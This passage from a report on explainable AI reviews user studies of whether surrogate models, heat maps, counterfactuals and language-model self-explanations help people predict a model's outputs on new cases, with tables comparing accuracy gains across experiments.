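The argument that surrogates can give understanding leaves open whether users gain it. Fleisher doesn't base his defence on any user study, although he defines understanding as including an ability to exploit what one has learned, which researchers could test. Sullivan calls for user studies and mentions several, but she assesses LIME and SHAP qualitatively. Páez regrets how few such studies there are, citing a survey in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included one. Of the three, only he lists the insulin study by van der Waa and colleagues, in a footnote that doesn't discuss its results. Rudin's paper appeared before that study. The study couldn't have shown how an unfaithful surrogate affects users anyway, because its rules were exact.

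None of these authors gives a numerical prediction, but each view suggests a result that an experiment could look for.

| View | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Rudin | People predict a readable model better than a black box with an equally simple surrogate |
| Fleisher | People with a local surrogate correctly predict the effect of small changes, even if it is inaccurate elsewhere |
| Páez | People with a simple global surrogate answer more what-if questions about the model correctly than people with local explanations |
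| Sullivan | People draw fewer wrong conclusions when an explanation makes its limits clear |

The advantage that Rudin's view predicts may be small. An exact description removes the surrogate's errors, but people can still misapply it. If people apply both descriptions equally well, raising φ from 0.9 to 1 improves accuracy by 0.1 × (2q − 1), which is 6 percentage points for q = 0.8. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, an experiment would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Exact descriptions did not detectably improve people's predictions of the insulin adviser or of the simpler detector of fake reviews.

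The furniture experiment fits Fleisher's view, since LIME users were usually right about the effect of making an item longer. The hotel review experiment gives Páez some support, since people edited reviews more successfully after studying a global surrogate than after studying LIME. The closest evidence for Sullivan's view comes from anchors, which include the conditions under which they apply. Students who saw one anchor skipped many cases, and on three of the four tasks they made fewer wrong predictions than students who saw one LIME explanation.

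A sharper test would score people separately on cases where the surrogate and the model agree and cases where they disagree. With two possible outputs, someone who gives the surrogate's answer 80% of the time (q = 0.8) will be right in 80% of cases when the two agree and 20% when they disagree. Someone who has learned where the surrogate fails will score above 20% on the disagreements, while someone who mistakes the surrogate for the model will score lower on them the more carefully they apply it.

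## Whether other kinds of explanation transfer better

People may predict a model badly because its surrogate is wrong in places, or because any explanation of past cases is hard to apply to new ones. Experiments that test only surrogates can't easily separate these causes. If heat maps or counterfactuals helped people predict new cases much better than surrogates do, the problem would probably be specific to surrogates.

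The small experiments described so far give little sign that other kinds of explanation transfer better. Past examples did not detectably help people predict the insulin adviser's recommendations, and prototypes did not detectably help Hase and Bansal's students in the forward test. Larger experiments have since tested other kinds of explanation.

### Heat maps and new photographs

In their 2016 experiment with huskies and wolves, Ribeiro and colleagues asked students whether they had noticed the snow, but did not ask them to predict the classifier's answers. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) asked participants for such predictions in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, using the same type of network and a similar set of photographs.

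They ran the same procedure on two other models. One sorted leaves into two plant families that a layperson can't tell apart by shape. The other was a standard image classifier, tested on kit foxes and red foxes, which it often confuses. In all, 1,150 online workers took part. After screening, about 240 remained for each set of photographs, or about 30 in each of eight groups.

Six groups each saw heat maps made by a different method. A seventh group saw no maps, and an eighth saw maps of whatever was visually striking in the photograph, which were unrelated to the model. Each person studied five photographs with the model's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new photographs without maps. They did this three times.

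Colin and colleagues, unlike Hase and Bansal, used different people for the conditions with and without explanations, so practice can't account for a difference between the conditions. They also left out the true labels. For the huskies and the foxes, they chose photographs so that the model got half of them wrong. They didn't do this for the leaves, because few online workers know any botany.

The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds for the group without maps, and each other group's difference from it in percentage points. The averages are calculated from the published results for each round. A dagger marks the gains that Colin and colleagues found significant.

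| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map unrelated to the model | −3.0 | +1.6 | −3.8 |
| Saliency | +4.0 | +9.6† | +0.1 |
| Gradient × input | +4.1 | +4.5 | −3.2 |
| Integrated gradients | +9.5 | +8.3† | −1.3 |
| SmoothGrad | +12.4† | +9.8† | −4.4 |
| Occlusion | +13.3† | +7.4 | −4.5 |
| Grad-CAM | +20.9† | +7.4 | −6.3 |

The results for huskies and leaves are among the best evidence that people can apply explanations to cases they haven't seen explained. Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's late layers, raised accuracy by 20.9 points on the huskies, far more than LIME did in Hase and Bansal's forward test.

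During the test, however, people could look back at a "reservoir" of training photographs, which Colin and colleagues provided so that forgetting would not affect the scores. The experiment therefore tests whether people can apply what they saw to a new photograph, but hardly tests whether they remember it. Even with this help, the Grad-CAM group mispredicted the model's answer for about one in six husky or wolf photographs in the last round.

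The experiment could also easily miss modest gains. On the huskies, a gain of 12.4 points was significant but one of 9.5 was not. The results with unrelated maps only weakly support Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The losses were only 3 to 4 points, and on the leaves the group with unrelated maps did slightly better than the group without maps.

### Measuring usefulness as a ratio

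Colin and colleagues express these results as a score called Utility. For people who have studied K photographs,

Utility-K = (accuracy after studying them with explanations) / (accuracy after studying them without).

A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The overall Utility summarises the curve as K rises from 5 to 15. Grad-CAM scored 1.34 on the huskies, so people who had seen its maps made 34% more correct predictions than people who had seen none.

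The ratio makes models harder to compare because its maximum depends on how well people do without help. On the leaves, people got 75.2% right without help, so even perfect predictions of that model would give a Utility of only 1.33, just below Grad-CAM's score on the huskies.

Grad-CAM removed 54% of people's errors on the huskies (20.9 of 38.4 points), and SmoothGrad removed 40% on the leaves (9.8 of 24.8). The gap looks larger in the Utility scores, which were 1.34 and 1.13. On the foxes, no method helped meaningfully by either measure.

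### Why the maps failed on foxes

Colin and colleagues considered three possible reasons why the maps didn't help with the foxes. One was that the maps might not have been faithful to the model. To measure faithfulness, they deleted the pixels a map ranked most important and recorded how far the model's score fell. Faithfulness by this measure did not predict usefulness. Where maps did help people, some of the most faithful methods were the least useful.

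Another possibility was that the maps were too complicated. The researchers estimated complexity by how well each map compressed as a JPEG file. Simpler maps seemed more useful for one set of photographs, but the maps for the foxes were not noticeably more complicated than the others.

They favour the explanation that a heat map shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not which feature of that part mattered. If a map highlights the ground beneath a wolf, anyone can see that the ground is snowy. If it highlights a fox's ear, the viewer still has to work out whether the model used the ear's length, shape or colour, since both species have ears. The researchers used software to measure how alike the two classes looked in the highlighted regions. The more alike they looked, the less useful the maps were, and the foxes looked most alike.

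This account is plausible, but it depends heavily on a comparison between three sets of photographs. The fox model may also have had no rule as simple as "snow means wolf". A direct test would be to add a few words to each map, such as "long ears", and check whether people then predict the fox model better.

Surrogates for tabular data rarely have this weakness. A rule such as "fewer than six hours of sleep" gives both the feature and the value that matters. People still failed to predict well from such rules, so their failure must have a different cause.

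### Counterfactual and causal explanations

In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Warren and colleagues compared counterfactual and causal explanations with a control group, using an app that judges whether people have drunk too much to drive. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different output, such as "she would have been over the limit if she had drunk more". A causal explanation presents the same information as a reason for the actual output, such as "she was under the limit because she drank little".

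People who received counterfactual explanations predicted the app's decisions better than the control group, both in the training phase, when they saw explanations, and in the later test. Causal explanations also seemed to help slightly, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. But people were more satisfied with the counterfactuals and trusted them more.

Warren and colleagues describe this as an effect without transfer, because the benefit was no different in the test than in training. In this report, transfer means a benefit that remains on new cases after the explanations are removed. Their result meets that definition, so it is more encouraging than their wording suggests.

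Celar and Byrne (2023) looked more closely at what people learn from such explanations. In their first experiment, 177 adults saw 16 cases with an app's decision and an explanation, then predicted its decisions on 16 new cases without explanations. About half used the alcohol app. The others used an app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. The researchers made this second app by renaming the features of the alcohol cases (units of alcohol became pH, for example) and keeping the logic.

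Counterfactual and causal explanations led to equally accurate predictions (p = .71), although people rated the counterfactuals as more helpful (p < .001). The experiment had no control group, so it can't show how much either kind of explanation helped.

A later experiment with 184 other people comes closer to an answer. The researchers reversed every decision the apps made and changed the explanations to match. For instance, drinking less could now put someone over the limit.

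| Accuracy in predicting the app | Alcohol | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Normal app | 66% | 56% |
| Reversed app | 42% | 52% |
| Average of the two | 54% | 54% |

Someone who ignored the app and relied on common sense would get 66% right with the normal alcohol app and 34% with the reversed one, an average of 50%. Averaging therefore removes the advantage of knowing the true answers, as Hase and Bansal's balanced test cases do. After averaging, people scored 4 points above guessing for both apps. This seems to be all they learned about the apps themselves, and some of it may have come from the 16 decisions rather than the explanations.

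This calculation suggests that most of the apparent success with the alcohol app came from what people already knew about drinking. But it combines experiments with different participants, and people may have refused to learn from an app that was obviously wrong.

The explanations also gave little information. "She would have been over the limit if she had drunk more" is true of almost anyone under the limit, and it leaves out how much more. All the cases were close to the limit, where the amount matters most. A counterfactual with a number, such as "if she had drunk two more units", would be a fairer test of counterfactual explanations.

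When Celar and Byrne asked a third group whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical, participants given counterfactuals did better than those given causal explanations (p < .03). The counterfactuals may have made people more willing to go ahead, rather than more knowledgeable. Participants given them were about 15 points more accurate when the right answer was to go ahead and about 8 points less accurate when it was not, as would happen if they simply said "yes" more often.

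### Tasks that people know something about

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared four kinds of explanation with no explanation:

- feature importance, which ranks the features for the model as a whole
- feature contribution, which gives each feature's effect on one prediction, much as LIME's weights do
- nearest neighbours, which are similar past cases
- counterfactuals

In one task, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people judged whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first task.

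For each of 32 cases, people made a prediction, saw the model's prediction with or without an explanation, and predicted again. An exit survey then tested their understanding of the model. The control group saw the same number of predictions, so the comparison shows what explanations add to experience with the model.

Wang and Yin extended the work in *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022), which covers three experiments and includes a more complex model. They tested whether each explanation improved people's understanding of the model, helped them recognise when it was uncertain, and helped them trust it to the right degree. On the unfamiliar task, many of the explanations did none of these. Feature contribution met more of the criteria than the other kinds did on the familiar task, even for the complex model.

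These standards cover more than prediction, so the result does not measure transfer. But the explanation most like a local surrogate did best, which gives no reason to think that people would understand models better if designers replaced weights with past cases or counterfactuals.

Familiarity may help because people can connect an explanation to something they know. A person who expects earlier arrests to raise the predicted risk only has to remember that this is true of the model. But familiarity can also mislead people, as it did with Celar and Byrne's reversed app, where those who relied on common sense did worse than chance when the app's decisions contradicted it.

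*Why not both?* (2023) gives some support to explanations in general. Participants answered nine multiple-choice questions at the end of the experiment. Those who had seen explanations were better at predicting the model and at identifying the features that mattered overall than those who had seen only its predictions. They were no better at spotting the model's mistakes. The questions covered five aspects of understanding, with about two questions each, so the prediction score is rough.

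### Explanations that stay in view

Some later experiments show people an explanation of the case they have to predict. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, adapted the procedure of Colin and colleagues for a model that identifies birds. Their 274 participants predicted the model's answer for four new photographs. Each group saw either a SHAP heat map, two similar photographs from the training data, both, or no explanation.

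Explanations that included similar photographs appeared to make the model easier to predict, but the photographs could give the answer away. In the explanations that the researchers classed as high-quality, both photographs showed the species the model had chosen. Participants also had a reference picture of each species, so they could find the answer by matching pictures, without learning anything about the model. Colin and colleagues had removed explanations from their test to prevent this.

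Recent work on language models has a similar limitation. A language model can write an explanation of its own answer, and researchers ask whether a reader can then predict the model's answer to a related question. Such an explanation is not a surrogate, because it produces no outputs to compare with the model's. The reader has to decide what the explanation implies for the related question, and sometimes it doesn't imply any particular answer.

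Suppose a model answers that a tortoise can outlive a horse, and explains that tortoises often live for more than 100 years. A reader may infer that it will also say a tortoise can outlive a dog. If that prediction is right, the explanation may have helped, but most readers would have guessed the answer anyway. The explanation is more useful when the model is mistaken. If the model had said that tortoises live for ten years, readers could use that figure to predict answers that their own knowledge would not suggest.

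Two studies from 2026 compare predictions made with and without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* uses both people and language models as predictors. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* uses only software, so its results are not evidence about people.

Even with human predictors, this design tests whether people can use an explanation while they have it, as in Hase and Bansal's test with edited cases. To test transfer, researchers would show people a model's explanations for one set of questions, take the explanations away, and ask them to predict the model's answers to different questions. The test would also need a balance of questions the model gets right and wrong.

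### The gains side by side

The table lists the gain in accuracy over no explanation, in percentage points. People predicted new cases without seeing explanations of those cases. The table includes the surrogates tested earlier for comparison.

| Experiment | Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Colin and colleagues, huskies | six kinds of heat map | +4.0 to +20.9 |
| Colin and colleagues, leaves | six kinds of heat map | +4.5 to +9.8 |
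| Colin and colleagues, foxes | six kinds of heat map | −6.3 to +0.1 |
| Hase and Bansal | LIME | +5.7 |
| Hase and Bansal | anchors | +0.9 |
| Hase and Bansal | prototypes | −2.6 |
| Arora and colleagues, BERT | LIME | −0.7 |
| Arora and colleagues, BERT | weights of a global surrogate | +3.4 |
| Arora and colleagues, BERT | integrated gradients | −0.5 |
| *Features of Explainability* | counterfactuals | positive |
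| Celar and Byrne | counterfactual or causal | not comparable: no control group |
| Wang and Yin | four kinds | not comparable: general test of understanding |
| *Why not both?* | explanations against predictions alone | not comparable: part of a general test |
| Casolin and colleagues | heat maps, examples or both | not comparable: explanation in view |
| Language models' own explanations (2026) | written reasons | not comparable: explanation in view |

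Comparisons within one experiment are the most reliable, because they use the same model and the same kind of test. They show no clear advantage for explanations that aren't surrogates. On the hotel reviews, users' predictions were almost equally accurate with LIME and with integrated gradients. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, LIME had a higher estimated effect on accuracy than prototypes, but the estimates were too uncertain to rank the two.

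The large gains all come from one set of experiments with photographs, in which the model mattered at least as much as the explanation method. Grad-CAM raised people's scores by 20.9 points on the huskies and lowered them by 6.3 on the foxes. Other kinds of explanation can therefore transfer as weakly as surrogates do. People seem to predict best when the model follows a simple pattern that they can recognise as soon as an explanation points to it.

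LIME might work as well as Grad-CAM for such a model. Nearly all the students who saw LIME's explanations in 2016 noticed the snow or background, the cue they would have needed to predict the classifier. Nobody appears to have run the same prediction test with LIME on the husky photographs, although Colin and colleagues estimate that testing another method costs about $50 per set of photographs.
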